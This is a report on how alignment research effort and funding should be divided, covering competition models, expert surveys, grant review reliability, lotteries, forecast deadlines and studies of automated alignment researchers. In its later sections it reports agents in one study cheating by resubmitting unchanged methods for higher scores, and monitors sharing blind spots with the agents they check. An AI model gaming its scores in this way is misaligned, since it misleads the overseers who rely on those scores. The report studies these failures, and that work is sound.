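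An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the most conventional project has a 40% chance of success, and the chance falls smoothly to 30% for the most unusual ones. Let d be the distance between the two projects, from 0 (the same project) to 1 (opposite ends), and let the correlation between their results be 1 − d. If the projects are equally far from the middle and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

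(1 + d)p − dp²

When d is 0 this is just p, because the second team adds nothing. When d is 1 it is 2p − p², the usual formula for independent projects. If the teams share the prize equally when both succeed, the model gives these results:

| | Distance between projects | Each project's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What two competitors choose | 0.38 | 38.5% | 47.6% |
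| What is best for society | 0.85 | 32.8% | 51.5% |

Each competitor chooses a project more likely to succeed than the socially best one, so together they are less likely to solve the problem. A funder who judged proposals one at a time by their chance of success would make the same mistake.

Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar", although they call the result tentative. They also find that competition often makes teams take too much risk. Suppose the quality of a rival's result will fall between 4 and 5. A team that could produce a result in the same range might prefer a project that ranges from 3 to 6, because only the better result is rewarded. So competing researchers may take risks in how they carry out a project even when they choose one similar to their rivals'.

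Other economists have started from different assumptions and reached different conclusions. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) finds that neither society nor firms care about correlation as such. In the model in *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), more intense competition increases the variety of projects, and a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Theory alone therefore doesn't establish that competition makes research too uniform.

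Some evidence suggests that what helps a scientist's career can narrow a field. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a study in which James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the tools may not account for the whole gap in output.

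The winner-takes-all assumption only partly fits alignment. Several partial solutions may all be useful, and many researchers would be happy for someone else to solve the problem. But researchers still compete for jobs, grants and conference places, and reviewers find familiar work easier to judge. Funders could offset this by asking what each proposal would add if the field's main approaches failed, and giving more money to those that would add more. In the example, funders who did this would favour the unusual project even though it has the lower chance of success.

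### Looking for neglected agendas

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, calls its strategy the "neglected approaches" approach. It argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the plausible ideas, so a team should try many unusual ones, expect most to fail, and expand those that do well.

One of its ideas is self-other overlap, which involves training a model so that its internal activity when processing statements about itself resembles its activity when processing similar statements about others. The company's researchers hope that a model which represents other people more as it represents itself will be less likely to deceive them. In simple test scenarios, the trained models gave deceptive answers less often. This result justifies more work, but it doesn't show that the method would keep a capable model from lying when it has a strong reason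 to.

The strategy suits the company because a firm with engineers and its own revenue can build a quick test of an odd idea without first convincing a grant committee. In Zollman's terms, such a firm does the exploration that individual researchers have little reason to do.

The success of testing neglected ideas depends on how well the company filters out the bad ones. Suppose 2% of neglected ideas are good. If the company tests 30, there is a 45% chance that at least one is good. But if the test also passes 10% of the bad ideas, about three bad ideas will pass on average for every 0.6 good ones, so only about one in six of the ideas that pass will be worth expanding. A neglected agenda that passes one small test therefore needs a second, harder test before it gets a large team.

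### When convergence is a good sign

Some researchers object to seeking variety for its own sake. If several people start in different places and each conclude that the same problem is the important one, their agreement is evidence that they are right. The alignment theorist John Wentworth said in an interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from extremely different directions and were all working on basically the same problem, which is what abstraction is and where people's concepts come from. He thought people's views tend to converge the longer they work in the field, because they have to work through several layers of difficulty in an approach before they see the main obstacle.

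When researchers agree on which problem is best to work on, the strength of that evidence depends on how independently they chose. Suppose there are ten plausible problems, one of which is the best. Each of three researchers has a 40% chance of finding it and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If they work separately and all choose the same problem, there is a 96% chance that it is the best one, because three people rarely make the same mistake by accident. If there is a 10% chance that all three followed one influential person, who also had a 40% chance of being right, the figure falls to 61%. If the chance that they followed someone is 50%, it falls to 44%, only slightly above the 40% for a single researcher.

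Alignment theorists read the same forums and often know each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. A funder could check how independently they reached their views by asking each of them what changed their mind and when. If three researchers were each forced to the same problem by a different failure, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if they had all read the same essay.

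Researchers who converge on the same problem can still use different methods. Three people can study where concepts come from using three kinds of mathematics, and one may succeed where the others fail. The approach that works may also be a further development of a popular one, in which case the field would gain more from varied attempts to develop it than from a new agenda.

Crowding is a real concern for an agenda with hundreds of staff, even if its problem is the most important one. It is a weak reason for three theorists to leave a field that has about a dozen. They know the problem well and would lose time by moving, so they should probably stay. A funder who wants more variety should look for it among researchers who haven't yet chosen an agenda.

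## Can anyone tell which approach has the highest expected value?

A funder who steers newcomers towards one agenda because she thinks it has a higher expected value than the others needs to estimate at least four probabilities: that the problem it addresses is real, that the agenda would solve it, that the solution would come in time, and that developers would adopt it. She can multiply these probabilities because each assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

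Here are invented estimates from two reasonable people for the same agenda.

| | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is real | 90% | 30% |
| The agenda solves it | 30% | 10% |
| The solution comes in time | 60% | 20% |
| Developers adopt it | 60% | 20% |
| All four | 9.7% | 0.12% |

Rosa's estimate is three times Tom's on each of the four questions, which isn't a large difference for questions this uncertain. But the estimates are multiplied together, so Rosa thinks the agenda is worth 81 times (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) as much as Tom does.

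This is the worst case, because Rosa is more optimistic on every question. If a coin toss decided who was more optimistic on each question, their totals would match three times in eight, differ ninefold half the time, and differ 81-fold one time in eight. Real disagreements are probably larger than coin tosses would produce, since people who like an agenda tend to rate it highly on everything.

Some of the disagreement doesn't affect the ranking. If Tom doubts that AI could ever take over, he will discount every agenda aimed at preventing takeover by the same factor, and he may still rank those agendas in the same order as Rosa. A funder therefore doesn't need to settle whether AI could take over to choose between two such agendas, but she does need to consider it when comparing work on takeover with work on misuse. She also has to estimate how much her own grant would change the total, and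 people can disagree about that too.

### Surveys and interviews

In *Expert Survey*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank topics in technical AI safety research by expert opinion. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers on the topics, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey listed 105 topics by category. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the topics in them.

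For importance, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving a topic's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. For tractability, they used the same scale to rate how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each topic a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

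Twenty-nine of the topics had too few raters to be ranked. The table shows some of the other 76, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Topic | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
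| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Model organisms | 22 | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) | 15.70 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Practical work on evaluations ranked highest, and six of the top ten topics concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. Theory mostly ranked low, partly because the tractability question penalises work that needs more than two years. But the importance question had no deadline, and the raters still scored decision theory and embedded agency (how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about) below debate. The raters had chosen the category themselves, so they were not outsiders hostile to it.

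The exact ranks mean little. The top topic ranked first because all three people who rated it gave it a 5 for importance. If a fourth person had given it a 3, it would have dropped to joint fourth.

The raters also disagreed sharply on some topics. Variance, a measure of spread, would be about 2 if people picked answers from the five-point scale at random. It was 2.97 among the 12 people who rated whether anyone could make progress on verifiable and robust AI architectures, so many of them must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. It was 2.95 for the importance of feature and circuit analysis, the core of ambitious interpretability. The raters agreed most about detecting hidden capabilities, where the average variance among 16 people was 0.29.

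The survey is a poor guide to expected value, though it is better evidence of which work its respondents find worthwhile. Different people rated different topics, so a generous group could have raised the scores of the topics it rated. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether this happened. The rating scale is also too narrow to capture large differences in expected value. Debate scored only 31% higher than embedded agency, but that doesn't show how much more it is worth, because someone who gives an agenda a 10% chance of success and someone who gives it 1% might both tick "disagree".

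Earlier interviews suggest that expert opinion changes quickly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research non-profit FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations of models, and governance research. About a year later, the survey's respondents ranked feature and circuit analysis 60th, although they ranked validating and applying interpretability methods 13th. By then, sparse autoencoders had begun to produce disappointing results. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different and answered different questions, but both favored evaluations.

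The interviewees also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Common complaints included too much theoretical argument, too little independent thought and a history of ignoring policy. Many criticised MIRI, and nobody from MIRI was available to reply. A few thought that people in AI safety spend too much time working out how their research will have an impact. That complaint is reasonable if the answers can differ 81-fold.

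### Do reviewers agree about a single proposal?

Reviewers can fail to agree even about grant proposals, which are more specific than research agendas and might be expected to be easier to judge. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same set of 25 real applications, copying the review procedure of the NIH, the US medical research funder. The reviewers showed no agreement about quality in either their scores or their written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

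Discussion made the reviewers on each panel agree with each other without making their judgments more reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

The test was harder than ordinary reviewing because the reviewers had to separate excellent proposals from good ones. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded all the applications, some immediately and others after revision. Measures of agreement fall when all the proposals are similar, so reviewers may still be able to recognise a bad proposal despite these results.

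*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study with more encouraging results, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.75 for good reliability. A score of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from differences between applications. Reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing them would barely reduce it. Specialists chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

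More reviewers would help. In the earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite, a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.17 and 0.37, so a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers for each application to reach a reliability of 0.75. That would be expensive in any field, and for some alignment work it may be impossible. The learning-theoretic agenda has three researchers, and there may not be 15 other people in the world who could judge a proposal to join them.

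### Can experts predict which ideas work?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so a better test is whether experts can predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models summaries of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The team took the ideas and the correct answers from published papers and removed the results from the summaries.

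They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. On 45 pairs of ideas, the majority vote of the five experts was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time, but about two-thirds of them had published on the topic they were judging.

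Wen and colleagues report that each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, similar to the agreement among reviewers at a leading AI conference. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the 75% is weak evidence of a shared view. The experts were mostly guessing, and their guesses differed. Even when the team picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers, accuracy was only 60%, which could easily be luck.

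A language model did better after training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers published before June 2024. Every test pair included at least one idea published after that date. The system was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which slightly understates its ability because the team marked an answer wrong if reversing the order of the two ideas changed it.

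The system beat the experts by seven pairs out of 45. Coin tosses would match its score about 4% of the time. It also got 21 right out of 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each testing. Coin tosses would do as well about 8% of the time. The larger test set is more convincing, although Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the system relies on accidental features of the summaries. For example, it tended to pick complex and specialised ideas, but it still did better than chance when those ideas lost.

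*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this work to small models with 8 billion parameters, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards.

The question in both studies is easier than the one a safety funder faces. Each study compares two methods on an existing benchmark, and the answer is available within months. A funder has to compare agendas with different goals, often for systems that nobody has built, and no benchmark will ever measure which would have prevented a catastrophe. If experts do no better than chance on the easier question, she shouldn't trust anyone's confident ranking of agendas. Experts may still be good at rejecting hopeless ideas, which the studies rarely tested because both ideas in each pair were usually good enough to publish.

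### Did the field put too much into reinforcement learning?

In 2022, safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for more diversification. They complained that the field had once concentrated too heavily on reinforcement learning because it looked like the most likely route to AGI.

Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, recalled that many people once thought the first generally intelligent system would look like AlphaGo, the breakthrough people were excited about at the time. Language models came closest instead, so someone who spent those years training small agents in games was studying something quite unlike a chatbot.

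But the work remained relevant. Krakovna's backflip example used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use to train chatbots. They also use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason and carry out long tasks, which has brought back the old problem of models gaming the reward. Filan himself pointed out that AlphaGo and language models both start by learning from examples and are then trained with reinforcement learning.

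So later events support about half of the criticism. Researchers were wrong about what the first impressive general systems would look like, but right that reinforcement learning would matter. It is harder to say whether they put too much into it, because nobody seems to have counted how safety researchers divided their time in those years, and MIRI was working on something else. The language models of 2017 were also so weak that studying them might not have taught much about safety. The best version of the criticism is that moving a few people to language models around 2018 or 2019 would have taken little effort away from other work and given the field a head start. That would have been a good decision even for someone who still thought reinforcement learning was more promising.

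Filan suspected that the field was making the same mistake again. He guessed that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo. Among the interviewees who discussed it, seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven would focus on language models regardless of how likely they are to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can study them now. If Filan is right, some of today's research on language models may still be useful for a system that the researchers didn't foresee, as some of the earlier work on reinforcement learning was. A funder can't tell in advance which research that will be, but she can ask each team which of its results would still hold for a different kind of AI.

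### Staged grants and independent funders

A funder who can't rank agendas reliably can still reduce the cost of mistakes, for example by paying for a short first stage and continuing only if the work passes an agreed test.

Suppose she has £3 million, and each project costs £100,000 for the first year and £400,000 to finish. One project in ten would turn out to be valuable. If she funds six in full, she can expect 0.6 valuable results. Now suppose she reviews projects after the first year and passes 80% of the valuable ones and 30% of the others. With the same money, she could start 12 projects, finish about four of them, and expect 0.96 valuable results. But if she passed 80% of both kinds, she could expect only 0.57, slightly fewer than if she had funded six in full.

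Staged grants therefore help only when a year's work provides some evidence of its eventual value. Experiments on current models often provide it within a year, but new theories usually don't, so a one-year review of theory projects would mostly eliminate them for being slow. The researchers may also leave for a more secure job before the review. A theory grant could have a three-year first stage and a test agreed at the start.

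Having several independent funders is another protection. Suppose each funder has a one-in-three chance of supporting an unfashionable agenda. If a single funder controls all the money, the agenda has a 67% chance of getting nothing. If three funders judge independently and each controls a third of the money, that chance falls to 30%. The agenda receives the same amount on average either way, but with diminishing returns, a likely small grant does more good than an unlikely large one. If the agenda needs a critical mass of researchers, the opposite may be true, and the funders would have to pool their money.

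The experiment with the NIH applications suggests that separate panels can reach independent verdicts. Funders in AI safety may be less independent, because the field is small and they can easily rely on the same few advisers. A second funder who uses the first one's advisers adds money but hardly any new judgement. Independence also has a drawback when a project could do harm, for example by speeding up dangerous capabilities, because each extra funder makes it more likely that somebody will approve it.

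### Lotteries among good proposals

Krakovna's suggestion of a lottery has become more respectable since 2017, as several research funders have tried one. Usually reviewers accept the best applications, reject the worst, and draw lots among the rest.

This makes sense only if reviewers can't usefully rank the middle group. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reviews the evidence from the NIH. In an analysis of 130,000 funded grants, those with scores one standard deviation worse than average received 15% fewer citations and produced 14% fewer follow-up patents, so the scores had some predictive value. But a reanalysis found that nearly all of that value came from the top 2% of scores. Within the top 20%, the scores ranked a more successful grant above a less successful one only about 54% of the time. The NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff between the top 10% and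 the top 20%, where its scores are least informative.

An accuracy of 54% is slightly better than chance, so an unbiased panel would still choose slightly better projects than a lottery. The argument for a lottery is that panels are probably biased. If reviewers consistently prefer familiar work, they will keep rejecting unusual proposals, and the field could lose more from that than it gains from the extra four percentage points. A lottery also saves the time reviewers spend arguing over near-ties.

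New Zealand's Health Research Council has run a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. According to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, the scheme gives NZ$150,000 a year to four unconventional projects and treats all eligible proposals as equally deserving. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has tested partial lotteries since 2017 in a programme that funds 30 to 50 projects a year from about 500 applications.

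The Swiss National Science Foundation used chance much more sparingly, and its panels drew lots for only 8 of 134 applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. Some panel members had doubts at first but became more willing over time. Applicants seem to accept the idea too. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants, and most approved of random selection. However, researchers who dislike lotteries may not have applied.

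These trials show that funders can run a lottery without serious opposition, but not that it leads to better research. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches an experiment that could test this. A British health funder would take the proposals that outside reviewers considered good enough, then choose among some by lottery and have a committee choose among the rest as usual. The funder would then compare how much each set of projects had improved patients' health.

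Alignment has no outcome measure equivalent to patients' health, so the same experiment couldn't show which method reduces more risk. But it could show whether a lottery funds a wider range of agendas and how much reviewing time it saves. A lottery would also create a fair comparison group, because winners and losers would differ only by chance. If most of the losers did the same work anyway with money from elsewhere, the grants were adding less than the funder thought. A fund that receives thirteen applications for every grant would have plenty of losers to follow.

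### Asking researchers to state their uncertainty

Funders could make better estimates if researchers said more precisely what they don't know. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for alignment papers. Under one, researchers would keep an "uncertainty register", a list of what remains unknown, with numbers where possible, and update it as evidence comes in. They would also report how well their past estimates had matched the results. Under another, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. Reviewers would score a paper on each principle from 0 (absent) to 2 (met).

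Navaie applied a simpler checklist to ten alignment papers. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or the remaining risk. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. The four papers on red-teaming and robustness, where worst cases are the subject, tested the worst case, but the six on human feedback and mechanistic interpretability didn't. In a separate audit of eight papers, structured statements of uncertainty scored close to zero.

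Navaie marked the papers alone, and ten is a very small sample. The result on independent checks also looks worse than it is, because nobody has had time to replicate a new finding when it is first published. Other teams do sometimes test alignment methods later, as they did with sparse autoencoders. The finding about uncertainty is more useful. Alignment researchers readily admit that their work has limits, but they rarely say how likely those limits are to matter.

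An uncertainty register would help a funder most if it covered the four questions that Rosa and Tom answered. Most papers contain a sentence on why the method might reduce risk. If researchers added a rough probability for each step, with a reason, the funder could see, for example, that two teams agree about the danger and the method and disagree only about whether companies would pay for it. She could then look for evidence on that one point. The numbers would be guesses, and a table can make them look more scientific than they are, so she should use them to find disagreements and not to calculate a ranking.

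Navaie also recommends structured expert judgement, a procedure that gives more weight to people whose earlier estimates were accurate. Alignment researchers can't build a record on whether their agendas will prevent a catastrophe, but they can predict the results of next month's experiments. It takes about 150 yes-or-no questions to distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing, so funders who want to know whose judgement to trust in five years would need to start collecting predictions now.

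## How do deadlines and automated researchers change the split?

Funders who start collecting predictions now may know in five years whose judgement to trust, but dangerous AI could arrive before then. Deadlines also affect the choice between research agendas, because some take much longer than others to produce anything useful.

Suppose theory has a 0.3 chance of making advanced AI safe, but only if researchers have twelve years before it arrives. Experiments have a 0.15 chance whether researchers have three years or twelve. If the two deadlines are equally likely, theory's chance is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the same as that of experiments. If the three-year deadline is 70% likely, theory's chance falls to 0.09, while that of experiments stays at 0.15.

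Someone who can fund only one kind of work should therefore choose experiments once the short deadline is more likely than not, but a field can do both. In the table, adding a second team of experimenters raises the chance that experiments succeed from 0.15 to 0.20. "One team of each" assumes that theory and experiments succeed or fail independently.

| Odds of a three-year deadline | Theory only | Experiments only | Two teams of experimenters | One team of each |
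|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

If the odds of a short deadline are 70%, theory alone is much worse than experiments alone. But a field that already has one team of experimenters gains more from adding theorists than from adding more experimenters, unless those odds are above about 80%. So expecting a short deadline is a good reason to fund experiments first, but a weaker reason to fund no theory.

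### How far apart the forecasts are

The forecasts that Shah and colleagues collected for Google DeepMind's safety plan differ by decades, and some have changed substantially. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of 2052 for AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Two years later she moved the median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. In 2021 Tom Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, using broad reference classes rather than the details of how AI might develop.

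These forecasts concern different events, and all of them predate the automated researchers of 2026. They are better evidence of how much forecasters disagree than of when advanced AI will arrive. Shah and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions made before 2015, in which experts contradicted each other and agreed on a date no more than non-experts did.

These forecasts differ enough to change the choice between theory and experiments. A straight line between Cotra's two later figures gives a 43% chance of advanced AI by 2038, twelve years from now. With the success rates above, theory would have about a 0.17 chance of success, slightly better than experiments. Davidson's estimate would give theory about 0.27. Someone who thought AGI was 70% likely by 2030 would give it 0.09 at most.

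Google DeepMind's alignment team has recently put more weight on short deadlines. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might work even for superintelligence, and avoided the immediate priorities of the company's Gemini models. It now also works on aligning those models, partly in case near-future versions of Gemini drive AI research themselves. Farquhar and Shah (2026) concede in a companion post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, that the team's focus on future systems probably made it late to some useful work on present ones. The team still plans to invest in aligning very powerful AI, because it knows of no other approach that might keep working as systems improve.

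### Where an extra year of work matters most

Researchers should also consider their leverage over each scenario, as Cotton-Barratt advised. With about 600 dedicated staff and growth of about 21% a year, the technical field will do roughly 2,200 researcher-years of work in the next three years and 25,300 in the next twelve. A year of work done now is therefore a much larger share of the total if the deadline is short.

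If every doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, that year raises that chance about eleven times as much under the short deadline. Someone who gave the short deadline only a 10% chance could then reasonably plan for it. This is the best argument for urgent, practical work, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that AGI is close.

The argument treats all researcher-years as interchangeable, which is least true of theory. A theorist often needs last year's result before she can start on the next one, so twelve people can't do twelve years of such work in one year. If theory needs twelve years, starting late can make it fail, no matter how many people join later. A few theorists should therefore start now, even though the field will have far more staff in ten years. For the shortest deadlines, extra work achieves almost nothing if three years is too little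 time to develop a method and get companies to use it.

Automation complicates both points, because machines may do most of the later work.

### What automated researchers can do

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, on whether language models can speed up alignment research as they already speed up AI development. In the underlying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers.

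A broader test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- seeking power
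- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored it. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

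Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its later title is more accurate because the agents worked only on faults that people already knew how to measure.

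### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

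However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that left the model's general abilities intact scored above zero. Even one test would have shown a researcher the problem, and they might have fixed it. Anthropic's most striking figures, 85% for the agents and 20% for people on deception, compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

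Chen and colleagues accept most of this and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. That is a fair reading, and the result is useful to a funder because trying 150 methods by hand would take a team months.

The agents mostly proposed similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, and on power seeking 95% used one family of methods. A thousand copies of one model could therefore crowd onto an approach more completely than Kitcher's chemists did. But they are also easier to redirect. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model judged novel, the winning methods became much more unusual and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations, the unusual method did much better on power seeking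 and worse on sycophancy. Funders can't get different ideas from people this quickly just by asking for them.

The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The true number may be higher, because the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8 and could share the agents' blind spots.

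In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is an early sign that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that kind of audit, so the result could overstate how much Opus 4.8's behaviour improved elsewhere.

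### When nobody supplies the score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a less well-defined job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments to produce its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

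The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses close to those of the original authors, then rejected them after testing them on small datasets they had assembled themselves. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, the agent added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

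Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew a machine had written the work, and may have preferred their own way to answer the question. But the faults Kirgis and colleagues describe are serious, and a run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of them. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the task probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues defined success in advance and built a program to measure it, while Kirgis and colleagues let the agents choose what evidence would answer the question, and the agents chose poorly.

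### Research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had drawn a related distinction in an essay on automating alignment research. He thinks people can check empirical alignment research much as they check biology or physics, by using new experiments to test predictions drawn from earlier ones. Conceptual research can't be tested this way, so people can only think about it and argue, as they do in philosophy, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. His examples of conceptual research include identifying threats that nobody can test yet and judging whether a whole safety strategy makes sense.

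Carlsmith's category of conceptual research is narrower than what this report calls theory. He considers formal proofs easier to check, because mathematicians can usually tell whether a proof is correct. Others can therefore verify a theorist's theorem, but whether its definitions capture what matters about a real AI system is a conceptual question and hard to check.

He proposes automating the empirical part first. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods for overseeing AI, and people could use the best methods to judge conceptual work done by machines. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without any major advance that experiments can't test. He expects such advances to be necessary for superintelligence.

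Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that the empirical part is so easy to check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they point out that every safety experiment involves judgements about which behaviour to look for and what the result implies for a more capable model. Someone then has to combine many results into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

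Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. Agents run five studies, each of which would detect misalignment 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. All five find nothing. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 0.008%. If there is a 10% chance that all five share a blind spot, it falls only to 2.4%, about 300 times as high.

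Bowkis and colleagues think shared blind spots are likely, because copies of an agent have the same weights and training. They also expect mach​ine errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer might not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

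### Should people move to theory?

If machines can run experiments at $4 an hour, people may have a comparative advantage in theory. Carlsmith's distinction partly supports this, since machines are hardest to trust with conceptual work.

But AI agents may be able to do much of the formal work too. The Alignment Research Center's contest to predict the outputs of random networks has a clear score, and agents already do well on that kind of problem. People who move to theory because of automation should therefore choose the conceptual part, such as deciding what a safety guarantee should promise, though few engineers can make that move quickly.

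Deadlines are also a reason against a general move toward theory. As machines get better at experiments, they can also speed up AI development, which makes the three-year deadline more likely and leaves less time for slow theories. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Rohin Shah, Shah expects the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so years rather than months would pass between their arrival and an explosion in AI progress. That might give theorists some time, but probably not twelve years.

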